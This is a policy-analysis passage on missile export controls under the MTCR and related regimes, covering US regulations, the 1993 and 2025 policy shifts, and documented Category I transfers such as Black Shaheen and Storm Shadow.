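The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments coordinate exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, relies mainly on a duty to report. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) summarises its purpose as promoting transparency in these exports and building consensus. Its dual-use list has a basic tier and a sensitive tier. For basic items, members report twice a year, in aggregate, the exports to non-members that they have refused. For sensitive items, they report each refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60, and also report licences and transfers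 in aggregate twice a year. A member that approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years must notify the others within the same 30 to 60 days. That notice comes after the approval, whereas the MTCR's no-undercut policy calls for consultation before it. Wassenaar members promise "extreme vigilance" over a very sensitive subset of the list, but a refusal by one member doesn't oblige any other to refuse.

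The Chemical Weapons Convention, a binding treaty with 193 member states, sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their civilian uses. The schedule determines how much of a chemical a plant may handle before its government must declare it, and how closely inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) will watch. Governments must declare production above 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, which industry uses in bulk, and above one tonne for most of the weapon ingredients in Schedule 2. The schedules also restrict transfers. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, only to other members and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance. Since 2000, members have generally not been allowed to send Schedule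 2 chemicals to non-members, and they need an end-use certificate to send them Schedule 3 chemicals. These restrictions depend heavily on whether the recipient has joined the treaty, while the MTCR Guidelines treat Partners and non-Partners alike.

The MTCR has some reporting of its own, including denial notices and the advance notice of Category I transfers that Christopher Ford describes. The published Guidelines don't specify the terms of that advance notice. According to Brockmann and colleagues, the Partners keep a compendium of their consensus decisions but don't make it public, so outsiders can't check how far ahead a government must give notice or how much detail it must include. Other Partners can use the notice to object before the supplier transfers the item, but they can't veto the transfer.

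A presumption of denial acts before the export. If governments keep to it, the missile is not exported, but the presumption alone gives other governments no information. A government that has quietly lowered its standards may look the same from outside as one that has received better applications. A reporting duty lets governments see patterns that no single supplier would notice, such as a country buying one flow-forming machine from each of five suppliers. But if they learn of the sales six months later, the machines are already in use.

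Reporting also depends on governments being candid. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which relies on voluntary information-sharing and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of the convention until defectors exposed the programme. Inspections can help, but they make reporting more intrusive, and the United States rejected one proposed verification method for the convention because it might have revealed proprietary information. The MTCR's database is open to all Partners, including Russia, so a government that has refused a buyer because of sensitive intelligence may hesitate to explain its reasons fully.

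In practice, case-by-case review and a duty to report overlap. A government may turn down a doubtful sale because it doesn't want to report it, and under the no-undercut policy, one government's report of a refusal gives the others a reason to pause. Much of the MTCR's collective restraint on Category II items comes from these notices, because the Guidelines don't prescribe an outcome. But the notices cover only refusals. If the wheel company went to Italy first and Italy approved the machine, nothing in the published Guidelines would specifically require Italy to tell the other Partners.

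## How United States policy hardened the presumption and relaxed it for partners

American officials apply the MTCR Guidelines through a Commerce Department regulation for dual-use goods and a State Department regulation for weapons, and they follow presidential policy for both. Much of the strictness towards Category I came from presidential policy, so presidents could tighten it in 1993 and loosen it in 2025 without changing the Guidelines.

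### From the Guidelines to American regulations

The Commerce Department's rule for missile technology is section 742.5 of the Export Administration Regulations. Under the version in force in April 2026, BIS still considers each application for a listed item "on a case-by-case basis" and refuses any export that would make a material contribution to the spread of missiles. The section defines missiles by the Category I threshold, so officials judge a Category II item, such as a flow-forming machine, by what it would add to a Category I system.

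Section 742.5 does not contain the phrase "strong presumption of denial". Its only sign of a separate default for Category I is a note that the Commerce Department added to carry out the 2020 drone policy. Under the note, applications for Category I drones slower than 800 km/h "will not be subject to a policy of denial", which implies that applications for other Category I systems are. The drafters may have used "policy of denial" loosely, but taken literally it leaves less room for exceptions than the Guidelines do.

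BIS lists six factors for officials to consider, most of them similar to those in the Guidelines. One that the Guidelines lack is whether the exporter already has a contract. The BIS regulation still sets special dates for some old contracts, such as 19 January 1990 for certain batch mixers.

The American rule also varies by destination, which the Guidelines do not:

| Application | Default under section 742.5 |
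|---|---|
| Listed items to Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom | No licence needed |
| Navigation equipment and certain jet engines, as replacement parts for manned aircraft, satellites, land vehicles or ships | Favourable consideration |
| Other listed items to most countries | Case by case, with refusal if the contribution to missiles is material |
| Listed items to China | Case by case, plus a review of the risk of military use |
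| Listed items to Russia or Belarus | Policy of denial, except for civil space cooperation |

Russia and the United Kingdom are both MTCR Partners, yet US export policy treats them very differently. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters generally needed a licence to send dual-use missile items to Britain and Australia before April 2024. The department then dropped the requirement to support AUKUS, the two countries' security partnership with the United States. Because the exemption depends on the destination and not the item's category, on its face it covers the Category I manufacturing equipment that the department controls. Officials would therefore not apply the presumption of denial to exports of that equipment to either country, since they would have no licence application to review.

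For military items, the U.S. Code requires the State Department to keep a list of every Annex item that the Commerce Department doesn't control, as part of the Munitions List of weapons and related goods. The State Department identifies these items by putting "(MT)" at the end of the relevant entries, according to the eCFR. The mark is the same for both categories, so exporters can't use it to tell which default applies. Before approving a licence for any of these items, the State Department must refer the application to the Secretary of Defense.

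The State Department has been more cautious than the Commerce Department about AUKUS. Since 2024 it has let authorised companies and agencies in the three countries trade many defence items without a licence, under an exemption described in the Federal Register. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* excludes items marked "MT" from the exemption, with some exceptions. An American company can therefore send a dual-use missile component to Britain without a licence, but usually has to apply for one to send a military component.

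### Sanctions that differ by category

Congress added missile sanctions to the Arms Export Control Act in November 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Denial of transfer of missile equipment or technology by United States persons*, the president must punish an American company or individual who knowingly trades in an Annex item in breach of export law. The penalty depends on the item's category:

| | Category II item | Category I item |
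|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 years | At least 2 years |
| Government contracts | None relating to missile equipment or technology | None at all |
| Export licences | None for missile equipment or technology | None for anything on the Munitions List |

A manufacturer that illegally exported a machine for winding composite fibre would lose its missile business for two years. If it illegally exported a rocket stage, it would lose every government contract and could not get a licence to export a tank or a fighter aircraft either. The second penalty could put a company that depends on the Pentagon out of business.

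Foreign companies face almost the same two levels of penalty under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* if their exports contribute to missiles in a country that doesn't adhere to the MTCR. The U.S. Code uses the Category I system to define "missile", much as the Commerce Department does. If a foreign company's trade has "substantially contributed" to such a missile programme, the president must also bar its products from the United States for at least two years, whichever category the goods belonged to. A company could therefore face an import ban for selling a stream of Category II parts, but might not face one for selling a single Category I item of little use to the buyer. A parallel provision of the U.S. Code separates the two categories for dual-use goods.

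The sanctions generally don't apply if the government of an MTCR adherent authorised the export under its own law, or if the buyer is in an adherent country. If Italy licensed a Category I export that Washington thought contrary to the Guidelines, the Italian exporter would normally be safe from American sanctions unless it had obtained the licence by fraud. American law thus preserves the "sole and sovereign judgement" that the Guidelines leave to each government, at least for adherents.

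The U.S. Code makes it easier for the president to waive the sanctions for foreign companies than for American ones. The president can waive them for a foreign company if the waiver is essential to national security and Congress gets 45 working days' notice. For an American company, the product must be essential and the company must be its only reliable source.

All of this gives exporters a strong reason to ask for permission, particularly for Category I items, but it does not make officials more likely to refuse.

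### The policy of September 1993

In August 1993 the Clinton administration was considering easing export restrictions so that countries with legitimate space programmes could obtain American technology to develop launch vehicles, if their governments agreed to safeguards and monitoring (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Five senators from both parties objected in a letter urging the administration "in no way to lessen restrictions" on exports for launcher programmes (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

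The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), which President Bill Clinton announced on 27 September, kept the strong presumption of denial for complete space launch vehicles and their major components, whatever the destination. The United States would not support launchers in countries outside the MTCR. It would also "not encourage" new launcher programmes in member countries, because it doubted they made economic sense and worried about the spread of missiles. It would, however, consider exports for members' peaceful launch programmes case by case.

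That fact sheet sets specific limits only for space launchers. Van Diepen gives a fuller account in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, written after the policy changed in 2025. He says the United States traditionally prohibited all Category I exports, military or civilian, to non-members. For members, it would not encourage any missile or launcher programme that it had not supported before the MTCR began in 1987. In practice it generally supplied only the strategic missile programmes of Britain and France and the launcher programmes of Japan and the European Space Agency. The main exception outside the regime was Arrow, a missile defence project with Israel that also predated 1987.

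The cut-off protected cooperation that was already under way, such as American supplies of submarine-launched missiles to Britain. It also divided the Partners by when they joined. A country that joined in the 1990s and wanted its own launcher had accepted the same commitments as Japan but could expect much less help. Congress made a similar distinction in 1994, when it required the State Department to notify it of certain launcher-related exports within 15 days and explain why they were approved. Under the U.S. Code, exports to countries that were members on 17 April 1987, the day after the regime was announced, need no such report.

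Wilson and Swope (2025) argue in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* that the United States had turned a presumption of denial into "a policy of denial". Wilson is a former White House director of international space policy. They say officials refused technology even to close allies that had no weapons of mass destruction, treated launchers begun after 1987 as if they were weapons programmes, and rarely used the Guidelines' assurance that the regime isn't meant to impede national space programmes.

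The charge is fair for countries outside the regime. Even Van Diepen, who opposed the 2025 changes, describes the earlier rule for those countries as a prohibition, and the Commerce Department used the words "policy of denial" in its regulation. Under the decision rule set out earlier, this amounts to a bar of 1.

The United States overcame the presumption for some Partners. It supplied British and French missile programmes and exported Category I drones to four European allies, so the charge goes too far where Partners are concerned. The assurance about space programmes is also narrower than Wilson and Swope suggest, because its condition excludes nearly any rocket that can put a satellite in orbit.

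Wilson and Swope add that neither America's friends nor its adversaries ever adopted such a strict reading. They don't cite another Partner's regulations, but they mention that South Korea came to rely on Russian suppliers for space technology. Russia is a Partner, so at least one other member was willing to supply what the United States discouraged. This single case can't show that every other Partner was more lenient, and Russia is not a typical Partner.

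None of this put the United States in breach of the Guidelines, which never oblige a government to approve an export.

### What the January 2025 memorandum changed

President Joe Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on the MTCR on 3 January 2025, less than three weeks before he left office. The table compares Van Diepen's account of the earlier policy with the White House fact sheet on the new one.

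| Recipient or item | From 1993 | From January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military missile programme in a Partner country | Support generally only for Britain and France | Support possible for "certain partners" |
| Launcher programme in a Partner country | Support generally only for Japan and the European Space Agency | Case by case for vetted programmes |
| Launcher programme outside the MTCR | No support | Case by case for vetted programmes |
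| Military missile programme outside the MTCR | No support, apart from Arrow | Still a general policy of no support |
| Production facilities | Banned | "Complete" facilities banned |

The "partners" in the fact sheet are friendly countries "with strong export control systems", which may or may not belong to the MTCR. The administration didn't name them. Wilson and Swope infer that Australia and Britain qualify, because the fact sheet mentions AUKUS. They think India may also qualify, because the national security adviser announced the policy on a visit there.

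The memorandum made the presumption easier for officials to overcome but did not reclassify anything. Missiles and launchers remained in Category I. As Van Diepen explains, the administration had decided that certain exports to certain countries would count among the "rare occasions" on which the Guidelines permit approval. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had recently served on the National Security Council, defend the policy in similar terms in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. They write that the guidance outlines when an export can overcome the presumption, so that technical reviewers have clear foreign policy markers. If approvals to the favoured countries became routine, however, it would be hard to keep calling them rare.

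The treatment of military missiles for non-members is unclear. Van Diepen thinks the memorandum "apparently overturns" the prohibition on Category I exports to non-members. But according to the fact sheet, the United States will keep a general policy of not supporting their development or "acquisition" of Category I military missiles, and buying a finished missile is surely a form of acquisition. The two statements are compatible only if a general policy allows exceptions for the favoured partners, which may be what the drafters intended.

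The United States relaxed its policy further for space launchers. The fact sheet repeats the Guidelines' assurance about national space programmes, including its condition, and then promises case-by-case consideration for "select and vetted" governmental or commercial programmes. The 1993 policy had offered such consideration only to regime members.

The wording on factories may matter most. The Guidelines ban the transfer of production facilities for rocket stages, large engines and guidance sets as well as for complete systems. The fact sheet excludes "complete production facilities" with "all capabilities necessary to produce a Category I system independently". The United States Studies Centre reads this as an apparent narrowing of the ban. A hypothetical plant in Australia that made rocket motors but had to import its guidance sets from the United States could not produce a missile independently.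 It would seem to fall outside the fact sheet's exclusion, even though the Guidelines ban the transfer of a production facility for such motors.

Van Diepen reads the same policy as reaffirming the absolute ban. The fact sheet partly supports him, because it also says that American help will be "consistent with MTCR Guidelines". But Wilson and Swope expect the reform to make it easier for allies to produce American systems under licence, and the narrower reading of the ban would allow much more of this production. The published wording does not settle which reading is correct.

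### Van Diepen's objections and the replies

Van Diepen worries most about precedent. He argues that if Washington can stretch its national discretion to supply its friends, other governments can do the same for theirs, some of which are or will be American adversaries. A supplier could present the exports as space technology.

Vaddi and Craft reply that the old policy didn't stop the countries that matter most. North Korea and Iran developed missiles and drones outside the regime and exported them to Russia, which uses them against Ukraine. They also point out that American exports still require technology safeguards and agreements between governments. Countries that want favourable treatment now have a reason to tighten their own export controls, as Britain and Australia did for AUKUS.

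American leniency in 2025 can't explain what Russia, Iran and North Korea had done before then. But a precedent would affect suppliers that still restrain their own exports, which the reply doesn't cover. Safeguards on American exports also don't limit what other countries export.

His objection about space rockets is harder to answer. Western governments have opposed space launchers in Iran and North Korea, arguing that a launcher is practically a ballistic missile and deserves the same rules. The United States may now help a non-member build a launcher while refusing to help with its military missiles. In doing so, it accepts that a government can treat the two differently, and Iranian diplomats could use this as an argument against it.

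Vaddi and Craft cite India, Japan and Australia in response. All three had advancing launch programmes in 1987, and they now have substantial launch capabilities, have acquired military ballistic missiles and work closely with the United States on space security. This is a good reason to trust those governments, but it doesn't show that launchers can be separated from missiles. If anything, countries that ended up with both support Van Diepen's view of the technology.

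The defenders hold that the recipient matters more than the type of rocket. The United States can still object to an Iranian launcher because of Iran's record, but it has to persuade other governments that the record justifies the objection, instead of pointing to a rule that applies to everyone. Wilson and Swope want the regime to find ways to distinguish commercial launchers for trusted allies from ballistic missiles, and liquid-fuelled launchers from solid-fuelled ones. If the Partners agreed on a technical distinction of that kind, it would meet part of Van Diepen's objection, but the 2025 fact sheet does not contain one.

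Van Diepen also predicts that American companies will suffer, because the new policy supports foreign competitors. Vaddi and Craft think those competitors will appear anyway. They note that the number of space launches worldwide tripled in 15 years and that American space companies already import many components. They see a greater danger in other countries building their industries without American participation. Neither side estimates how the policy would affect American sales.

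The defenders' most ambitious claim is that selling more missiles can help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Vaddi and Craft argue that South Korea, Taiwan and others feel pressure to acquire nuclear weapons as they come to doubt American protection, and that strong conventional missiles would give them an alternative. This is plausible, but it is a prediction. It also reverses the thinking of the officials who designed the regime in the 1980s, who saw the spread of missiles as a step towards the spread of nuclear weapons.

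### Proposals to go further

The change of president did not reverse the policy. On 9 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14268, on speeding up defence sales. According to the United States Studies Centre, the order directs the secretaries of state and defence to re-evaluate "restrictions imposed by the Missile Technology Control Regime", in order to strengthen allies and American industry. It calls for a review but does not itself replace the presumption.

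In May 2025 two Republican members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee introduced a bill to remove the presumption of denial for MTCR items going to three groups: NATO members, countries that American law treats as major non-NATO allies, and the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The January 2025 memorandum lets officials make exceptions for countries it does not name, while the bill would abolish the default for every country in these groups. Wilson and Swope list Israel and Taiwan among the major non-NATO allies. Neither is an MTCR Partner, so the bill would reach beyond the regime's membership.

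According to CSIS, the bill covers Category II as well as Category I. That is odd, because Category II items face a presumption of denial only when a government judges that someone intends to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the bill would remove the presumption even then, though its sponsors probably did not intend this.

In *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a CSIS paper from late 2025, Tom Karako, who directs the center's Missile Defense Project, proposes reversing the default to a "strong presumption for approval" when close allies and partners want to buy or build long-range missiles. The president could order this, or Congress could legislate it. Karako would keep the no-undercut policy and use the Annex as a guide to what countries of concern should not receive. He would also help allies build production capacity, for example by helping Japan and Australia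 produce Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the Guidelines' ban on production facilities is meant to prevent.

Karako objects that the January 2025 memorandum kept the presumption of denial and merely gave officials more discretion. But he considers it bolder than Trump's two drone reforms in one respect, because it applies to every kind of Category I system.

American export controls already include defaults that depend on the recipient. For certain quantum and advanced chip-making items, BIS presumes approval for some groups of friendly countries, presumes denial for countries of concern, and decides case by case for the rest. Karako would in effect extend this structure to missiles.

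Karako's proposal is hard to reconcile with the MTCR. The Guidelines make no exception for allies and allow Category I approvals only on rare occasions. A government that normally approved missile exports to several dozen allies would be ignoring that text rather than interpreting it. Karako seems to accept this, since he writes that governments should pursue these goals outside the regime if it can't accommodate them.

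### What had taken effect by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, little of the new policy had reached the published regulations. The April 2026 edition lists no amendment to section 742.5 after the AUKUS changes of 19 April 2024, so neither the January 2025 memorandum nor the September 2025 drone policy had altered it. In August 2024 the State Department said it was "reviewing other ways to facilitate collaboration" on items marked "MT", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of 'License Free' Defense Trade* (2024), but in December 2025 its AUKUS exemption still largely excluded them. Wilson and Swope had urged the new administration to remove technologies from the list of exclusions.

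The State and Commerce Departments issued draft rules on space exports for comment in 2024, and industry criticised the State Department's draft for ignoring what foreign companies already sell. On 20 August 2026 the White House published a new National Space Transportation Policy, which gives both departments 120 days, until mid-December 2026, to update their export controls so that American companies can sell more launch technology to allies and partners. Wilson welcomes the policy in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* but writes that such high-level changes have remained "largely unimplemented" in the detailed space regulations that companies work under.

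Section 742.5 already calls for case-by-case review, so the January 2025 memorandum could have changed how officials decide individual cases without any amendment to the regulations. The United States Studies Centre credits the reforms since 2018 as a whole with helping recent exports, including Tomahawks for Japan, Australia and the Netherlands, but doesn't trace any of these exports to the memorandum. Late in 2025, Karako still found it unclear whether the memorandum's changes had been "implemented in a meaningful way".

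The Centre expects the vague criteria to discourage both approvals and applications. It describes licensing officers as notoriously risk-averse, so an officer who isn't sure that a country qualifies will tend to refuse. A company or foreign government that can't confirm its eligibility in official guidance may decide an application isn't worth the expense. The Centre acknowledges that regulators often keep criteria vague on purpose, to preserve flexibility and stop applicants from gaming the process. It recommends training licensing officers and suggests that Australian companies submit applications partly to find out where the limits are. Vaddi and Craft similarly propose trial projects with close allies, such as ELSA, a European missile project.

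Some testimony suggests that caution of this kind existed before 2025. Vaddi and Craft report that companies and foreign partners believed they faced a de facto policy of denial and thought preparing applications was a waste of money. Karako writes that after the 2020 drone reform, the State Department's nonproliferation offices wrote the guidance for applying it, and that the resulting process added delays and conditions. All three authors want looser controls, and none gives figures. The Centre recommends that the government start collecting data on approval rates and processing times to find out whether the reforms work.

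The best numerical evidence is older and concerns different goods. Missile-related applications jumped in 2000, partly because the Commerce Department had introduced a presumption of approval for certain Indian and Pakistani organisations. Exporters knew which customers that change covered, but a company that wants to sell launcher parts to Taiwan under the 2025 policy has to apply to find out whether Taiwan is one of the "certain partners".

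## Category I transfers that were approved or refused

Governments rarely announce that they have overcome the strong presumption of denial, so outsiders have had to piece the record together from sales notices, parliamentary answers, trade magazines and occasional leaks. The table lists the main approvals known up to September 2025. In several rows the justification is inferred because the supplier never gave one.

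| Item | Supplier | Recipient | Year | Apparent justification | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris and Trident ballistic missiles | United States | United Kingdom | From the 1960s | Agreement older than the regime | Terms of the bilateral agreement |
| Arrow missile defence | United States | Israel | From before 1987 | Project older than the regime | None known |
| Large drones | United States | United Kingdom, France, Italy, Germany | By 2025 | Alliance | Limits on use, consultations, monitoring |
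| Tomahawk cruise missiles | United States | Japan, Australia, Netherlands | By July 2025 | Alliance | None known |
| Arrow 3 interceptors | Israel, with American consent | Germany | By 2025 | Alliance and defensive purpose | None known |
| Black Shaheen cruise missiles | France and United Kingdom | United Arab Emirates | 1998 | The suppliers' own way of measuring range | British safeguards on parts |
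| Storm Shadow cruise missiles | United Kingdom | Saudi Arabia | 2009 | None stated | None known |
| Armed drones | United States | India | By July 2025 | Treated as Category II | General conditions on drone sales |

### Agreements older than the regime

The United States agreed in 1963 to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines, and the two governments later extended the arrangement to Trident. According to CSIS, the MTCR allowed members to continue this kind of treaty-based cooperation with each other.

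Trident is the most powerful missile in the table and, like Polaris, was built to carry nuclear warheads. As worded, the Guidelines apply the presumption of denial to both missiles for two reasons: they far exceed the Category I threshold, and their recipient intends them to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Yet these sales have caused far less argument within the regime than some sales of conventional cruise missiles. Britain already had nuclear weapons when it bought Polaris, so the sale did not help create a new nuclear power.

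The Guidelines contain no clause exempting older agreements. Washington must therefore have counted the British sales among the "rare occasions" for approval, or relied on an understanding that the Partners haven't published. Either way, the justification sets a fairly safe precedent, because it applies only to projects that began before 1987.

The same reasoning covered the Arrow project, even though Israel is not a Partner.

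### Drones and cruise missiles for allies

Sources disagree about which countries received large American drones. The Congressional Research Service names France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom as recipients of Category I drones. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales*, writes that the United States had so far allowed American companies to sell large drones only to Australia, France and the United Kingdom. The trade publication Army Recognition lists the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, in the air forces of France, Italy, the United Kingdom, Belgium and Germany, and says Japan has bought some.

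The three lists count different things. The Congressional Research Service counts Category I exports, Kimball counts permission to sell "large" drones before mid-2020, and Army Recognition counts sales of one model, including some that may have come after the United States began treating slow drones as Category II. The first list is the most direct evidence of Category I approvals. If that list is right, Kimball's "only" is wrong unless all the exports to Italy and Germany came after mid-2020. France and the United Kingdom appear on all three lists, and Italy and Germany on two. The evidence that Australia, Belgium and Japan were Category I recipients is weaker.

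The disagreement matters less than it might, because every country on the three lists is both an MTCR Partner and a treaty ally of the United States. Christopher Ford's 2020 paper on New Paradigms Forum names qualities that count in a recipient's favour, including strong export controls, good standing in the main nonproliferation treaties, a mutual defence treaty with the United States, service in coalition operations and a record of using American weapons as agreed. A NATO member that had fought alongside American forces would do well on nearly all of these.

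The approvals came with conditions. A recipient of an unarmed drone needs express American permission to arm it, even with its own weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy also requires periodic consultations on how recipients use Category I drones, and some military drones are subject to closer monitoring and extra security rules.

The US government did not publish an account of how these exports had overcome the presumption of denial. Ford's complaint that Partners kept quiet about such cases therefore applied to his own government, which had among the most cases of any Partner.

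Approvals of Tomahawk, an American land-attack cruise missile, are harder to document. The United States Studies Centre counts those for Japan, Australia and the Netherlands as Category I exports, but doesn't describe the terms of the sales or officials' reasons for approving them. All three buyers are Partners and allies, which fits the pattern of the drone sales. But Tomahawk flies too fast to qualify for the 2020 exemption for slow drones, so officials had to overcome the presumption of denial unless they had another way to avoid it.

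The Centre also counts armed drones for India, a Partner but not a treaty ally, among the Category I exports. The drones are MQ-9Bs, a later version of the Reaper. Since July 2020, the United States had treated drones as slow as these as Category II. The White House described that policy as a decision to "overcome" the presumption for a whole class of drones. In practice, officials reviewing the Indian sale no longer had to apply the presumption, so the sale is poor evidence of what it takes to overcome it.

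### How far suppliers checked

The Guidelines make the supplier responsible for the end use of a Category I export. In 2004, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined how American departments had checked on exports of cruise missiles, drones and related technology.

The State Department issued 786 licences for such items between fiscal years 1998 and 2002, including one for a complete Predator B, the drone that became the Reaper. It attached conditions to 480 of them, but GAO found that officials had made no visits after delivery to check on any of those 480. Officials made visits for only four of the other 306 licences, and three of the four visits turned up problems, such as a buyer who could not confirm having ordered or received the goods. The Defense Department transferred more than 500 cruise missiles over the same period and did not monitor any of them.

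Most of the licences covered parts or technical data, and many of the cruise missiles were probably too small for Category I, so the figures don't measure how well the United States monitored its Category I exports. The State Department replied that it also learns of misuse from intelligence, embassies, law enforcement and the companies. It also pointed to checks made before licensing, but GAO found only six. A licensing official explained that many of the items were going to well-known users in friendly countries.

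That explanation is reasonable for a drone delivered to the Royal Air Force. But 129 of the licences were for countries such as Egypt, Israel and India, none of which was then a Partner. GAO also found that few other supplier governments reported checking on their exports after delivery. Under the decision rule set out earlier, an official who relied on inspections that were not going to happen would have set the threshold for approval too low.

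### A defensive missile with an offensive range

Arrow 3 intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. Its booster is powerful enough to fall under the MTCR, because it could in principle carry a warhead to a target on the ground. American companies and money helped develop the system, so Israel needs Washington's consent to sell it. Tom Karako writes in the CSIS paper that a restrictive reading of the MTCR used to rule out foreign sales, and that Germany is now buying Arrow 3 after years of opposition from the State Department.

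Karako calls the principle behind the opposition "peculiar", because interceptors cost much more than offensive missiles and a country that wanted to bombard its neighbours could easily find something cheaper. This is a good argument about what Germany is likely to do, but it doesn't show that Arrow 3 falls outside Category I, where the presumption of denial applies whatever an item's purpose.

Defensive purpose is therefore a better reason for overcoming the presumption than for ignoring it. Germany was also a NATO member with a long record in the regime. The public record doesn't show whether a defensive purpose would have been enough for a buyer without those advantages, or which factor changed the State Department's mind.

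### Black Shaheen and the measurement of range

The best-documented dispute over a Category I transfer began in the mid-1990s, when the United Arab Emirates wanted a long-range missile for its French-built Mirage 2000 aircraft. The British company GEC-Marconi offered one. According to Flight International, the British government blocked the first design because its range was close to 300 km, then cleared the design after the company shortened the range. Barrie, in the same magazine, gives a slightly different reason for the block: the Ministry of Defence thought the range could be increased too easily.

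GEC-Marconi's French competitor, Matra, offered a version of its Apache missile called Black Shaheen (also spelled Shahine). Because the missile was modular, a customer might be able to modify it to exceed the Category I threshold, and Barrie's sources in MTCR countries thought the sale might break the regime's rules "at least in spirit". Barrie expected that France would have to ask the other Partners for a one-off approval if the missile turned out to be Category I, but the Guidelines leave that decision to the supplier.

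France announced the sale in 1998, and it went ahead despite strong objections from the United States. In *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis reconstructs the dispute. Citing the cruise missile specialist Dennis Gormley, he writes that France and Britain calculated the missile's range at sea level, although it flies at high altitude, where the air is thinner and the engine uses less fuel per kilometre.

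Suppose, for example, that a missile with a 500 kg payload carries 140 kg of fuel and flies 2 km on each kilogram at sea level but 3 km at high altitude. Its range is 280 km at sea level, which puts it outside Category I, and 420 km at high altitude, which puts it well inside. Both figures are accurate. To bring the high-altitude range below the 300 km threshold, the manufacturer would have to reduce the fuel to less than 100 kg, and the buyer might later be able to add the fuel back.

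Something like this may have happened with the real missile. Lewis had seen reports that the manufacturer reduced Black Shaheen's fuel load to make the breach less blatant. The US Air Force's intelligence centre nevertheless put its range at more than 250 miles (about 400 km).

Britain's part in the sale was less visible. By then British Aerospace and Matra had merged their missile businesses, so the supplier was a British-French company. In January 1999 a member of parliament asked when the government had licensed the export. According to Hansard (1999), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister replied that Britain had issued no licence for the missile or its sub-assemblies but expected to license sub-assemblies to France, subject to "suitable technical safeguards". The minister didn't describe the safeguards. In December, another minister told the same member that the position was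 unchanged. Under this arrangement, Britain would license parts to a fellow Partner, and France would export the missile to the Gulf.

Bolkcom and Squassoni (2002), in *Cruise Missile Proliferation*, a briefing for Congress, wrote that governments had been debating the sale for four years, and blamed how easily a cruise missile's owner can trade payload for range. That year, at American urging, the Partners agreed on a common definition of range, which now means the distance a missile can travel one way on its most fuel-efficient flight path. For a drone, "one way" matters as much as altitude, because an aircraft that can fly 200 km out and return has a range of about 400 km.

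The new definition closed the sea-level loophole, but GAO found in 2004 that Partners still disagreed about whether particular cruise missiles could be modified to fly farther.

France does not seem to have argued publicly that it had a compelling reason to overcome the presumption. It didn't need one on a sea-level calculation, which would put the missile outside Category I. In *More Saudi/Storm Shadow/MTCR*, Lewis considered the missile's category still contested more than a decade after the sale. A supplier's own reading of the rules is the least demanding justification in the table, because it avoids the presumption entirely and the supplier never has to show that the buyer or the occasion is exceptional.

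### Storm Shadow for Saudi Arabia

France and Britain derived the Black Shaheen, an export version, from the missile Britain calls Storm Shadow. Storm Shadow's manufacturer, MBDA, says only that it can fly more than 250 km. Lewis cites a French Senate document that gives a maximum range of 400 km and an American estimate of 480 km, and he considers it largely settled that the missile belongs to Category I.

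British officials told the United States in October 2006 that an upgrade of Saudi Arabia's Tornado aircraft would probably include Storm Shadow missiles like those supplied to the Emirates. In April 2007 a Saudi Tornado was photographed taking off in England carrying one. This worried the leaders of both foreign affairs committees in Congress, who wrote to the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, in February 2008. They wanted an assurance that the administration would consult them before approving a request to sell Saudi Arabia such a missile.

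Neither Britain nor Saudi Arabia announced a contract. In late 2009 BAE Systems, which runs the Tornado programme, told investors of £1.2 billion in new weapons orders, and Al Defaiya's *Saudi Arabia Buys MBDA Missiles* (2010) reported, citing industry sources, that these included Storm Shadow. A leaked American cable, which Lewis discusses in Arms Control Wonk's *Saudi Storm Shadow Sale Confirmed* (2012), confirmed the sale. It recorded that in October 2009 the commander of the Saudi air force told an American official that his country would be acquiring Storm Shadow from Britain.

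The general mentioned it as a bargaining point because Saudi Arabia wanted the SLAM-ER, a shorter-range American missile. He said it was hard to understand why Washington withheld the SLAM-ER when Britain was supplying something more lethal. As of 2012, Lewis had found no sign that the United States had agreed to supply it. Lewis doesn't describe the SLAM-ER as a Category I missile, so the refusal may have had nothing to do with the presumption. But the conversation shows how one supplier's approval can put pressure on another.

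By 2009 the new definition of range had been in force for seven years, and the United States had interpreted it as ruling out further sales of this kind. British officials have not published an explanation for the Saudi sale. They may have judged that the Saudi version fell below the Category I threshold, or that Saudi Arabia's fear of Iran justified overriding the presumption of denial. Lewis quotes a trade journalist who found that, after the sale to the Emirates, people expected the Black Shaheen version to become an acceptable baseline for exports. If so, a sale that Washington had opposed became the standard for the next one. Van Diepen's warnings about precedent, described earlier, are about this kind of effect, and the Saudi sale is the best evidence for it among the known cases.

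### Missiles designed to stay under the line

A supplier can also avoid the presumption without stretching the rules, by building a missile that falls just short of the threshold. GEC-Marconi did this when it shortened the range of its missile for the Emirates. The best-known example is BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that Russia and India developed together. Its makers gave its range as 290 km.

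The Annex's Category II entries for complete missiles also generally start at a range of 300 km. If its makers' stated range is accurate, the finished missile is 10 km short of that and would fall outside Category II as well as Category I and its presumption of denial. Its engine and guidance system might still be on the list, as might the technology that Russia supplied during development, when India was not yet a Partner. GAO reported that members had raised questions about Russia's help and asked for further discussion of what the missile could do.

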